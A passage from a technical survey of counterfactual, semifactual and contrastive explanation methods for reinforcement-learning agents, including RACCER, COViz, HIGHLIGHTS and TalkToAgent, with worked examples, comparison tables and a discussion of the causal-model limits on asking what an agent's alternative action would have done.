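The objection matters most to someone who wants to predict the agent, since knowing what it would do in a situation that can never come up is of little use. An unreachable state can still help someone who wants to know what the agent reacts to. In Pacman, the screen without the ghost showed why the agent avoided the short path, even though ghosts don't simply vanish in the game.

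*STACHE* (2025) ignores reachability for this reason. It works on states made up of separate factors and treats two states as neighbours if they differ by one unit in one factor. It searches outwards from the current state, nearest neighbours first, and collects the connected states in which the agent keeps its action and the nearest ones in which it switches. This tests the policy in situations that ordinary play may never produce. As with impossible game screens, the agent's response to such a state may be poor evidence of how it normally plays.

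### Scoring a path instead of a picture

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, built reachability into the search itself. Their method looks for a short sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to a state $x'$ in which the agent picks the wanted action $a'$. It scores each sequence on three terms:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of actions in } A}{\text{largest number allowed}}$$

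$$F = 1 - \prod_{a \in A} p(a)$$

$$S = 1 - P(\pi(x') = a')$$

$R$ is the length of the path. $F$ is how improbable the path is under the agent's own policy, where $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ at that point. $S$ is the chance that the agent does not choose $a'$ on arrival, given that random events may change the situation along the way. The search minimises all three, although Gajcin and Dusparic call them reachability, fidelity and stochastic certainty, which sound like things to maximise. The preprint (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) omits the "1 −" from the formula for estimating $S$, and minimising the formula as written would favour paths that fail.

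$F$ is included because a reachable state can still be unrepresentative. Suppose the agent would go to the door if it held the red key, but it always prefers the blue one. A counterfactual state where it holds the red key is possible, but the agent would not get there by itself.

The total loss is a weighted sum, $L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$. With all weights set to 1 and at most five actions, two invented candidates compare as follows.

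| Candidate | $R$ | $F$ | $S$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action of probability 0.1, which succeeds half the time | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Three actions of probability 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, which succeed 95% of the time | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.576 = 0.424 | 0.05 | 1.07 |

The longer path wins, mostly because of $F$. Without that term the totals would be 0.70 and 0.65, nearly a tie.

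This makes it important how the method obtains $p(a)$. Many agents learn only Q-values, and RACCER turns these into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

$F$ depends partly on the scale of the rewards. In the grid world with keys and ice, going right had a Q-value of 14.5 and going down had 13. If these are the only two actions, the softmax gives them probabilities of 82% and 18%. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best route unchanged but reduces the probability of going down to about 0.00003%. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value goes right in both cases.

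### Growing the tree

Trying every sequence is out of the question. With six actions there are 7,776 sequences of length five, even before counting the different outcomes that chance can produce. RACCER instead grows a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action:

1. The tree starts with only the current state.
2. The search walks down from there to the edge of the tree. At each node $n$ it picks the action with the highest value of $-\bar{L}(n,a) + C\sqrt{\ln N(n)/N(n,a)}$, where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss found after that action, $N$ counts visits and $C$ is a constant. This favours actions that have led to low losses or that the search has rarely tried.
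3. At the edge, it tries every available action in the simulator and samples the states that may result.
4. It computes the loss for each new state. To estimate $S$, it runs the whole action sequence ten times from the start and counts how often the agent chooses $a'$ at the end.
5. It passes the results back up the tree to update the averages.

After 300 rounds, the method discards every state in the tree in which the agent does not choose $a'$, then returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

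The loss can't replace this validity filter. A single action of probability 0.95 that never leads to $a'$ has a loss of 0.20 + 0.05 + 1 = 1.25, which is lower than the loss of the first candidate in the table. But the filter checks only one sampled state, so a state reached by luck passes even if repeating the same actions would rarely produce it.

### Comparison with generated states

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with the image-translation method GANterfactual-RL in two small games. In the grid world, the agent must line up with a dragon and shoot it. The agent can chop down trees and walls that block its shot, but they can grow back. In Frozen Lake, the agent walks to a goal across squares, some of them icy, and may stay in place when it tries to leave an icy one.

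| | Grid world, GANterfactual-RL | Grid world, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Share of features changed | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Path length, $R$ | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Improbability, $F$ | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
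| Chance of failure, $S$ | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER's validity is perfect because of its filter, and it predictably leads on the last three rows because it optimises those terms. To score GANterfactual-RL on the same terms, Gajcin and Dusparic searched for each generated state in a tree of possible play up to 20 actions deep and assigned the worst value, 1, if it wasn't there. The scores near 1 therefore mean that the agent could reach few of the generated states, or at least that the search found few of them. Gajcin's thesis repeated the test with a different search, which could also start a few steps before the current state. That search connected fewer than 5% of the generated states to the original.

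More surprisingly, RACCER also changed fewer features, though it isn't designed to. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that GANterfactual-RL did worse because its design suits images better than short lists of features.

Most of RACCER's missing answers are for actions a well-trained agent would never take, so they are a smaller weakness than they seem. In the grid world, RACCER found nothing for 123 of 500 queries, and 80 of these asked for such an action. For example, the agent has no reason to go left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. That leaves 43 real failures, or 8.6% of all queries. In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 missing answers had the same explanation, leaving 5 failures in 400 queries. It is useful to know that the agent would never take an action in a given situation, and GANterfactual-RL can't show this because it produces a state for every request.

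Results for partly trained agents differ so much between runs that they are a weak basis for general claims about RACCER or GANterfactual-RL. In the 2024 experiments, RACCER answered only 43.5% of the Frozen Lake queries for an agent given a tenth of the usual training, and the validity of GANterfactual-RL there fell to 0.20. In Gajcin's later rerun, the tree search answered 88% of the Frozen Lake queries for such an agent, and in the grid world GANterfactual-RL did slightly better on the partly trained agent than on the fully trained one.

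### A simulator, waiting time and a different question

The method needs a simulator that it can repeatedly reset to the same state. This is possible with a game, but not with a hospital, a city street or a file of recorded decisions. Gajcin suggests learning a model of the environment from recordings, but that model's errors would carry over into the explanations.

The tree search was also slow in the thesis, taking about 27 seconds per answer in Frozen Lake and 44 in the grid world, while GANterfactual-RL, once trained, took a few thousandths of a second or less.

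The search also yields an answer to a different question. A user who asks why the agent didn't shoot wants to know what about the present situation stopped it. RACCER's explanation might be that the agent would shoot after moving up twice. That is true, but it describes the future. Several things may have changed on the way, including a tree that happened to grow, so the user can't tell which change made the difference. Even so, participants in RACCER's user study predicted the agent's actions modestly better with its explanations than with generated states.

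Gajcin's thesis therefore separates forward counterfactuals, which start from the present, from backward ones, which start a few steps earlier and show how the agent could have reached a different situation by now. Two new algorithms, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, search for forward and backward counterfactuals respectively. Both replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and randomly alters a population of 24 action sequences over 25 generations, keeping those that do best.

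The new algorithms return every valid state that no other beats on all three terms. They don't add the terms together, so nobody has to choose weights. Of the two candidates in the earlier table, one has the shorter path and the other has the more probable and more reliable path, so the user would see both. The thesis also redefines fidelity as the average of the action probabilities instead of their product, so a long path no longer counts against a candidate twice.

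RACCER-Rewind returns to an earlier state and simulates new chance events, so it isn't a counterfactual in the strict sense. A strict counterfactual would reuse the chance events of the actual episode, as the calculation of whether the agent would have slipped while walking did.

Gajcin tested both algorithms in the two small games and in two larger environments, a three-lane highway described by 30 features and a farm where the agent waters and harvests a tomato plant. Gajcin left the tree search out of the larger environments because it took about an hour per answer there. On the highway, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind answered every query but took about eight minutes per query, mainly because simulating the other cars is slow. On the farm, they took about a minute and a half per query and answered only about a third of the queries. When they did find an answer, repeating its actions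 led the agent to the wanted action only about a quarter of the time, because the weather kept changing.

### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would not have altered the decision. For example, the car would still have swerved even if it had been going half as fast. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) introduced the first methods for generating these explanations for learned agents. The paper cites psychological research by McCloy and Byrne, who found that semifactuals make an outcome seem more correct and harder to avoid. This finding supports using semifactuals, but it is also a reason for caution, because they could make a bad decision look inevitable.

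*STACHE* finds semifactuals as a by-product, because they are the connected states in which the agent keeps its action. The difficulty is choosing one worth showing, which means one where the decision was likely to change but didn't. For example, "even if you had earned twice as much, the bank would have refused the loan" is informative, while "even if you had earned less" is true but useless.

The two algorithms, SGRL-Advance and SGRL-Rewind, search forwards from the present and forwards from a few steps back, using the same evolutionary method as their RACCER counterparts. They too prefer short paths that are probable under the policy. Two further terms are meant to favour strong arguments and surprising events:

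- Stochastic uncertainty is the chance that the agent would choose the alternative action after the same sequence of actions. The search wants this to be high, although the agent must not choose that action in the state shown.
- Exceptionality is supposed to favour paths on which something unexpected happens. As the thesis prints it, however, the formula is the average probability of the transitions along the path, and the search prefers high values, which rewards expected events. The reported scores fit this reading. In Frozen Lake the average reached 0.85, but no transition there has a probability below 0.5, so a true measure of surprise could not exceed 0.5.

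The 2024 paper and most of the thesis also define a valid semifactual differently. In the 2024 paper, the agent must take the same action as before. In most of the thesis, the agent only has to still not take the alternative action the user asked about, which is a much easier condition to satisfy. If the agent went right and the user asked why it didn't go down, a state in which it goes up counts only under the second definition.

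Gajcin compared both algorithms with S-GEN, a classifier method that builds semifactuals by changing features directly. The table includes CitiBikes, a simulated bike-sharing network for which Gajcin used the stricter definition.

| Environment | Measure | S-GEN | SGRL-Advance | SGRL-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Queries answered | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| | Seconds per query | 56 | 686 | 685 |
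| Farm | Queries answered | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| | Seconds per query | 19 | 107 | 84 |
| CitiBikes | Queries answered | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| | Seconds per query | 206 | 136 | 132 |

These figures are for S-GEN set to produce one explanation per query. All its states for the highway and CitiBikes were possible, but 17% of its farm states were impossible. When set to produce three different explanations on the farm, S-GEN returned impossible states 60% of the time. It often varied the explanations by changing the day of the year, which makes two states numerically far apart without giving the farmer any new information. SGRL avoids this because five actions can't change the date much. Still, S-GEN was a much stronger competitor than GANterfactual-RL had been, and a user study found no significant difference between the methods.

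### Moving bikes between stations

CitiBikes is also the hardest test so far of whether the search for reachable states can handle realistic problems. Each action combines a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and a number of bikes, which makes 250 possible actions, compared with seven for the farm.

In Gajcin's thesis, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind found a valid and possible state for every query. But each state was five actions away, the maximum allowed, and the estimated chance that the agent would choose the wanted action after the same sequence was 0.00. The searches had reached states where the agent took that action by luck, and were unlikely to reach them again by repeating the sequence. Gajcin's explanation is that the more actions an agent has available, the fewer states lead it to choose any particular one.

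In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues published EARL, a Python library that lets developers apply GANterfactual-RL and all three versions of RACCER to their own agents through one interface. To connect it to CitiBikes, they had to write a simulator function that sets the network to an arbitrary intermediate state, because the searches must be able to run different actions from the same starting point.

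They then explained 100 of the 306 states the agent had encountered, choosing those where the best and worst actions differed most. All four methods answered 99% of the queries.

| Method | Training time | Seconds per explanation | Features changed | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 14 hours | 0.0007 | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | none | 191 | 31% | 100% |
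| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 | 59% | 100% |

Which method takes less time overall depends on how many explanations someone needs. By these figures, training GANterfactual-RL takes as long as generating about 1,400 explanations with RACCER-Advance. An operator who occasionally questions a decision would do better with RACCER-Advance, if a half-minute wait is acceptable.

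The success rate is high largely because the task was easier. Gajcin and colleagues specified no alternative action and accepted any state in which the agent acted differently. Read literally, this criterion would accept a state in which the agent moved nine bikes instead of ten. Without a specified alternative, or foil, such an answer can't explain why the agent didn't do what the user expected. They also didn't report the length, probability or reliability of the paths, which RACCER is designed to improve and on which it had done badly in the thesis.

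Another problem is that the altered states differ from the original in many features. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features, and RACCER-Advance changed about 22. In a bike-sharing network, customers keep renting and returning bikes while the agent acts, so a state only a few actions away can differ in most features. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people could understand such comparisons.

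## What would have followed from another action or another starting place?

A counterfactual state shows where an agent would choose differently, but not what the other choice would have led to. To find out, one can run the agent twice from the same state. In one run it acts as usual. In the other, the program forces a different first action, then lets the agent follow its own policy. The user compares the two trajectories after a fixed number of steps, $k$.

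In the grid world with keys and ice, the user would see the three-step route over the ice next to the seven-step dry route, and would have to infer why the agent preferred the ice. These methods differ mainly in who picks the alternative, how long the agent must follow it, and which moments the user sees.

### From a question to a foil policy

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) gives an early version of this kind of explanation. In its example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then going up. The alternative the user asks about, called the foil, is a plan, so forcing a single action would not answer the question.

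The method turns the plan into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the learned values, and $Q_I$ gives a bonus only to the actions the user asked about. In the world with keys and ice, going right is worth 14.5 and going down 13, so any bonus above 1.5 for going down makes the agent go down. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer a bonus to forcing the agent to follow the user's plan, because the agent can still leave the plan when another action brings more reward in the long run. But the user may then see the consequences of a slightly different plan from the one they asked about.

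The bonus shrinks with the distance $d$ from the state where the user asked the question, by the factor

$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, the bonus falls from its full size at the start to 37% of that at distance 2 and 2% at distance 4, after which the agent practically follows its own policy again. In the printed formula, the size of the bonus is the reward for the user's action minus the reward for the agent's action. This is negative whenever the user's action earns less, which would push the agent further from the plan, so the subtraction is presumably meant to be the other way round.

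The developer then uses a transition model, either existing or newly trained, to simulate both policies. The resulting states are coordinates and other numbers, so classifiers translate them into concepts such as "next to a forest" and outcomes such as "in a trap". The explanation lists the concepts and outcomes that occur on only one path. If both paths reach the goal but only one passes a monster, the explanation mentions only the monster.

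This keeps explanations short, but the lists ignore order and number, so five forest squares count the same as one. More seriously, the method by default follows the most probable transition at every step. On ice that is always a safe crossing, because the agent slips only 5% of the time, so the explanation would leave out the risk of slipping, which is the only reason to go around. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the method could instead keep all outcomes with their probabilities.

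*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) presents a method that learns which future states to expect on average after each action, rather than relying on a single trajectory. It then subtracts the expectations for the second-best action from those for the best, which gives a map of where the two futures differ. The maps were noticeably fuzzier for an agent with a neural network than for one that stored its Q-values in a table.

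### Showing the second-best action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use video instead of words. Their method, COViz, explains agents that drive a car on a simulated highway, where the actions are to speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent. At each state, find its best and second-best actions by Q-value.
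2. Force the second-best action, let the agent's policy continue, and record the seven states that follow.
3. Reset the simulator to the original state, take the best action and move on to the next state.
4. After 200 simulations, rank all the states by importance and show the pairs of trajectories for the top four.

In the video, the agent's car is green, and a red rectangle shows where the car would have been. Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, though the program can also use the worst action or one the user picks. Using $k = 7$ steps is a compromise for this highway, because the difference has no time to appear with fewer steps, and later events increasingly determine what the user sees with more.

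The importance of a state is the difference in value between the two places where the trajectories end:

$$Im(s_i) = |V(s^p_{i+k}) - V(s^q_{i+k})|$$

Here $p$ marks the trajectory after the agent's own action, $q$ marks the one after the foil, and $V(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state $s$ onwards. Suppose that after seven steps the green car is in a state with a value of 22 and the red rectangle is in one with a value of 15. The importance is then $22 - 15 = 7$. If the values were 22 and 21.5, the importance would be 0.5, and the program would probably not show that state.

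The measure comes from DISAGREEMENTS, an earlier method for comparing two agents that Amitai and Amir (2021) describe in *I Don't Think So*. One agent acts, and whenever the other would choose a different action, the program also follows the other's choices for a few steps on a separate path. Each agent may give the other's choice a low Q-value even though the choice hardly matters. For example, one agent might overtake a car on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore compare where the paths lead rather than the agents' Q-values at the point where the paths split.

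The formula leaves out the rewards the agent collects along the way. In the grid world, the agent has reached the lock by either route after seven steps and no reward remains, so the importance is 0, although one route is worth 1.5 points more. With $k = 3$, the agent that went right has already collected its 20 points and expects nothing more, while the agent that went down is four steps from the lock and expects 16. The importance is then 16, and the worse route has the higher end value. Adding the average reward collected so far to each end value would give an importance of 1.5 in both cases. The highway has no finishing point and gives rewards throughout, so the distortion is probably smaller there.

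### Why one forced action may change nothing

COViz could have picked its moments by an older method. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to summarise an agent's behaviour in a few short clips, and defined the importance of a state by its Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The gap is large for a missed highway exit, which can cause a long detour, and small for a missed city turn, where taking the next one often adds little delay. From 50 games of Ms. Pacman played by agents, the program kept five clips of 40 states each. A variant replaces a clip only with a more important one of a similar situation, so that the summary doesn't repeat the same scene.

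Amir and Amir name two weaknesses of the importance measure. When an agent has many actions, the worst may be one it would never consider. Later versions of the measure subtract the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. The measure also relies on the agent's estimates, so a badly trained agent may assign low importance to states that people would see as critical.

When Amitai and colleagues tried selecting states by Q-values for COViz, the agent usually returned to its original path after the single forced action, so the two trajectories looked almost identical.

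This can happen because Q-values are defined on the assumption that the agent follows its own policy from the second step on, so a large gap between them can reflect a brief loss. Suppose an agent earns 8 points for every step in the right-hand lane and is about to enter it. If the program makes it wait one step, it loses about 8 points and then changes lanes anyway. Seven steps later, the delayed car is in the same lane as the car that wasn't delayed. Raising the reward for that lane would widen the gap, but it would also give the agent more reason to move into it.

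The same can happen in the grid world. With a penalty of 50 for slipping, an agent that has been forced one step down will continue along the dry route, since the rest of it is worth 14 and going back to cross the ice is worth 13.5. If the penalty were 30, going back would be worth 14.5, so the agent would turn round and cross the ice, and someone who had asked about the dry route would never see it.

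Comparing end states screens out such pairs, but it can mislead the user. The user sees only the four states in which a deviation mattered most, out of all those visited in 200 simulations, and may conclude that the agent's choices usually matter that much. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of one. Someone must then choose the sequence, and a poor choice, such as braking five times on an empty road, would make almost any agent look good by comparison.

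Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, test a whole trajectory by deviating from it at each state in turn. They forbid the original action, make the agent take another and let it follow its policy from there. They choose a trajectory worth testing by multiplying the gap in Q-values at each state by a measure of closeness to the goal, $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, and averaging the results over the trajectory.

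Clifford and colleagues used a new measure to rank trajectories recorded throughout the training of an agent that lands a spacecraft. The top five earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps, whereas the top five by Q-value gap alone earned 117 and reached the limit of 1,000 steps. Every deviation from the best trajectory under the new measure lowered the reward, but some deviations from the best trajectory by Q-value gap raised it, which Clifford and colleagues count as a failed explanation.

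However, a deviation that does better may be the most useful result for someone checking an agent, because it points to a possible mistake. The method selects one of the agent's best trajectories before testing it, so finding no improvement there is weak evidence of how well the agent usually acts. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is also less informative for a fully trained agent, whose trajectories are nearly all equally good.

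### Starting the agent somewhere unfamiliar

All of these comparisons branch off from states that the agent visits in its recorded play, which is a limitation for anyone who plans to use the agent under different conditions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent in a four-room building. During training, the agent always starts in the top left room and takes nearly the same route to the goal, so no selection of clips from its training will show what it does in the top right room.

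One could place the agent there by hand, but in a more complex environment it is hard to tell which of the possible starting states the agent could ever reach. Frost and colleagues use a second policy to take it there:

1. Run the agent and pause at a random moment.
2. Let an exploring policy control it for a fixed number of steps and bring it to a state that it rarely visits.
3. Give control back to the agent's own policy for the rest of the trajectory.
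4. Show the user the part of the trajectory that starts from the new state.

Since the exploring policy uses only the agent's normal actions, it can't produce an impossible state. Ideally, it would visit each state as often as the agent will encounter it in use. Nobody knows those frequencies beforehand, so Frost and colleagues treat all reachable states as equally likely, and a user who knows more can adjust this. In their small grid, they programmed the exploring policy by hand to pick a reachable square at random and walk to it. A larger environment would need a trained exploring policy, and the explanation would leave out any states that policy failed to reach.

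Frost and colleagues consider five ways in which conditions may differ between training and use.

| Change | Should the method help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent starts in a new place that it could have reached in training | Yes | The explorer can take it there |
| B. It starts in a place that it could not have reached | No | No trajectory will show that place |
| C. The surroundings change, but the agent's internal description of them hardly does, as when a piece of wall is missing | Yes | The agent acts as if nothing had changed |
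| D. Actions have different effects everywhere | No | Trajectories differ even from the same starting state |
| E. Actions have different effects in a few places | Yes, in part | The user can learn what the agent does after the change has diverted it, but not where it will be diverted |

They tested only change A. Their argument for C is sound but hard to apply, because a user who sees that a piece of wall is missing can't tell whether the agent's network will treat the gap as a minor detail. If it doesn't, the training videos may be misleading.

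Frost and colleagues call the new starting points counterfactual states, but the agent need not choose any particular action in them, and there is no foil. The videos show what the agent would do from those states, so they are better suited to predicting its behavior than to explaining one of its decisions.

### Answering the user's own question

The alternative a user has in mind may not be the agent's second-best action. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that lets the user propose an action or a whole sequence of actions. The program simulates the agent's trajectory and the user's, then describes how they differ in terms of what earns or loses reward.

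For this it needs information that the agent's Q-values don't preserve. A Q-value is a single number, and a low one doesn't reveal whether the reason was a staircase or a long walk. Alabdulkarim and colleagues therefore train an additional network, an influence predictor, for each source of reward $c$. It learns from the same experience as the agent, using the rule

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

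where $r^c$ is the reward from that source alone. Because of the absolute value, a penalty counts as a strong influence and not as a low score. Suppose falling down the stairs costs 1 point and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent could fall on its third step from now, the influence of the stairs is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the earliest it could fall is the tenth step, the influence is $0.9^9 = 0.39$.

The program averages each influence separately over the two trajectories and puts the differences into a template. If the agent went down where the user expected it to go up, the explanation might be "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs". In more complicated worlds, the program uses only the proposed action and the next five steps, and reports the strongest influences there.

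The word "fear" is too strong, because the maximum in the rule makes $U_c$ a measure of how soon the agent would reach the stairs if it headed straight for them. An agent that never slips can walk past a staircase in complete safety, and the influence will still be high. If the agent avoided that route only because it was longer, the explanation could still attribute the choice to the stairs. Reward decomposition doesn't have this problem when it estimates each component for the policy the agent follows.

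Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well the influences account for the agent's behaviour in a small grid. The action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. This rose to 83% in states where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, and to over 90% at higher thresholds. The explanations are most reliable where an influence is strong, although a match in actions doesn't prove that the stated reason is right.

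A user may also want to ask about a style of behaviour instead of a specific action. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system in which a language model translates such questions into simulations. They tested it on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at the right level. The system handles three types of alternative:

- **Actions.** For "What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?", the system holds that voltage over a period the user chooses, 200 seconds in the example.
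- **Behaviour.** For a more "conservative" or "aggressive" agent, it smooths or exaggerates the changes in the original actions.
- **Policies.** For a comparison with, say, a simple on-off controller, the language model writes the controller as a program. Further copies of the model check the program and help to correct it.

The agent then takes over again. Holding the foil for a period solves much of the problem with forcing a single action, because the agent can't immediately undo the change.

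The behaviour questions rely on a smoothing factor $\alpha$:

$$a^{new}_t = a^{new}_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a^{prev}_t - a^{new}_{t-1})$$

Suppose the agent raised a pump from 2 to 4 volts in one step and left it there. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the "conservative" version goes to 2.6, 3.02 and 3.31 volts. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the "aggressive" version overshoots to 5, then swings to 3.5 and 4.25. As written, the formula only reshapes the voltages of the original run, so the new voltages do not respond to the water levels they change. A cautious human operator would respond to those levels, so the comparison may be unfair to the "conservative" version.

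With GPT-4.1, the system matched 97.5% of test questions to the right tool when the prompt contained a few examples. Most errors were on requests like "keep the same action", which fit more than one type. In one case, the water in a tank briefly moved away from its target before moving towards it, and the user asked what the opposite behaviour would have done. The simulation showed that the opposite behaviour would have fixed the problem in that tank, but worsened it in another and led to poorer control overall. This is a good answer to a "why not" question because it shows the user drawbacks that weren't visible in the original run.

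### Asking what the agent expected to see

The world-model method of Singh and colleagues also produces counterfactual states, and it needs no separate simulator. Their agent is based on DreamerV3, an existing design that compresses each screen into a latent space, predicts the next state there and trains the policy on these predictions. The forward model estimates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. They also train a reverse model to estimate $P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, using the recordings in reverse order, with the rewards removed and each screen paired with the action that led to it.

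There is a puzzle in this design. The reverse model should draw a state from which the user's action leads to the predicted outcome, but the current state already fits that description and explains nothing. Bayes' rule shows why the reverse model may prefer another:

$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \propto P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_t)$$

The middle factor is how often the agent took the action in that state. Suppose two equally common states both lead to the predicted one, and the agent took the action on 80% of its visits to the first but only 5% of its visits to the second. An accurate reverse model would give the first a probability of 80/85, or 94%. The recordings therefore favour states in which the agent tended to take that action. They also include play from early in training, when the agent behaved differently.

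Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed before they tampered with the objects in it, which probably also helped the experiment. A model that has only seen one kitchen is likely to redraw the altered one as it used to be. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) lists this type of error, in which a model replaces an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one. The error is useful in the reverse model because it reveals what the agent expected to see, but it is harmful in the forward model, which then predicts what would have happened in the wrong kitchen.

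### When the other future is only a prediction

What a developer must have in order to use each method varies considerably.

| Method | Who or what picks the foil | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | The user | A given or learned transition model, Q-values, and classifiers that name situations and outcomes |
| COViz | The program, by Q-value | A simulator that it can reset, and Q-values |
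| Frost and colleagues | No foil | A simulator and an exploring policy |
| Experiential Explanations | The user | Access to the agent's training, labelled reward sources, and a simulator or world model |
| Singh and colleagues | The user | An agent with a world model, and the recordings to train a reverse one |
| TalkToAgent | The user, in words | A simulator, the policy network, the reward program and a language model |

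When a learned model replaces the simulator, its errors grow with the length of the trajectory because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. A model with a 2% chance of a serious error at each step would make at least one such error in 13% of seven-step trajectories and 64% of fifty-step ones.

The model's predictions are likely to be less accurate for the foil than for the fact. The agent rarely took the foil action in training, so the model had few examples of what follows it, and *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* found that errors are most frequent where data are sparse. It also describes models that predict an average future regardless of the action. The fact and the foil would then look alike, and the user would wrongly conclude that the decision made no difference. One can test for this by randomly shuffling the actions given to the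 model. If its predictions hardly get worse, it wasn't using the actions.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a model can also produce believable trajectories and still rank the actions wrongly. Suppose a learned model of the grid world puts the chance of slipping on ice at 10% instead of 5%. Going right then appears to be worth 12 points, less than the 13 for going down. Both predicted routes look normal, but the comparison wrongly suggests that the agent made a mistake.

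The two runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that two plausible futures may differ in hidden background factors, so comparing them no longer isolates the effect of the decision. On a highway, for example, another car might pull out in one run but not the other. This can happen even in an ordinary simulator if it draws chance events afresh for each run. It is harder to avoid with learned models, because a model trained only on what did happen cannot by itself replay an episode with the same chance events under another action, as *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves.

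Developers can measure some of these errors before anyone relies on the explanations. Agents try many actions during training that they later abandon, so the recordings usually contain some cases in which the agent did take the foil action. A developer can hold these cases back, have the model predict what followed, and compare the predictions with the record. If the model predicts these cases badly, its predictions about actions the agent didn't take deserve little trust.

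## Which earlier actions would have prevented a failure?

When an agent crashes a car, people want to know what it should have done differently. They can't find out by running a new simulation with another action, because the car may arrive safely due to more favorable random events. The question is about the episode that happened, so the simulation has to keep that episode's random events the same.

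Suppose that in a certain situation action $a$ leads to a crash 30% of the time and action $b$ 10% of the time, and that the agent took $a$ and crashed. Action $b$ would have a 10% risk of a crash in a new episode, but its risk in the episode that crashed may be different, because the crash is evidence about the random factors in that episode, as the slip was for the agent that ran on the ice.

### What the data leave open

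In a structural causal model, the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

where the noise term $u_t$ contains all the chance in that step. Answering a question about the past then takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. One works out which values of the noise fit what happened, replaces the action, and computes the outcome with the same noise.

However, many causal models produce the same crash rates of 30% for action $a$ and 10% for action $b$. Among 100 situations that look identical but differ in their hidden noise, $a$ would crash in 30 and $b$ in 10, but which 10 depends on the causal model.

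| How the noise affects the two actions | Crashes with $b$ among the 30 where $a$ crashes | Crashes with $b$ among the 70 where $a$ is safe | Chance that $b$ would have crashed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same bad luck threatens both | 10 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Each action has its own luck | 3 | 7 | 1/10 |
| What is bad luck for one is good luck for the other | 0 | 10 | 0 |

No experiment can show which of these rows is correct, because nobody can take both actions under the same noise. The data are consistent with any answer from 0 to 1/3, so statisticians call the quantity non-identifiable.

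The data therefore don't fully support the claim that $b$ "would have" avoided the crash. They support the weaker claim that $b$ had at least a 2/3 chance of avoiding it, which holds in every row. But if $b$ crashed 25% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that it would have crashed in this episode could be anything from 0 to 5/6. Action $b$ would still be safer in general, but whether it would have helped this time would depend almost entirely on an assumption about the noise.

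The range is narrow when the failure was almost inevitable. If $a$ crashes 95% of the time and $b$ 40%, then in an episode where $a$ crashed, $b$ would have crashed with a probability between 37% and 42%. A well-trained agent rarely takes actions that are this likely to fail, so its failures will seldom be this easy to judge.

### The Gumbel-max model

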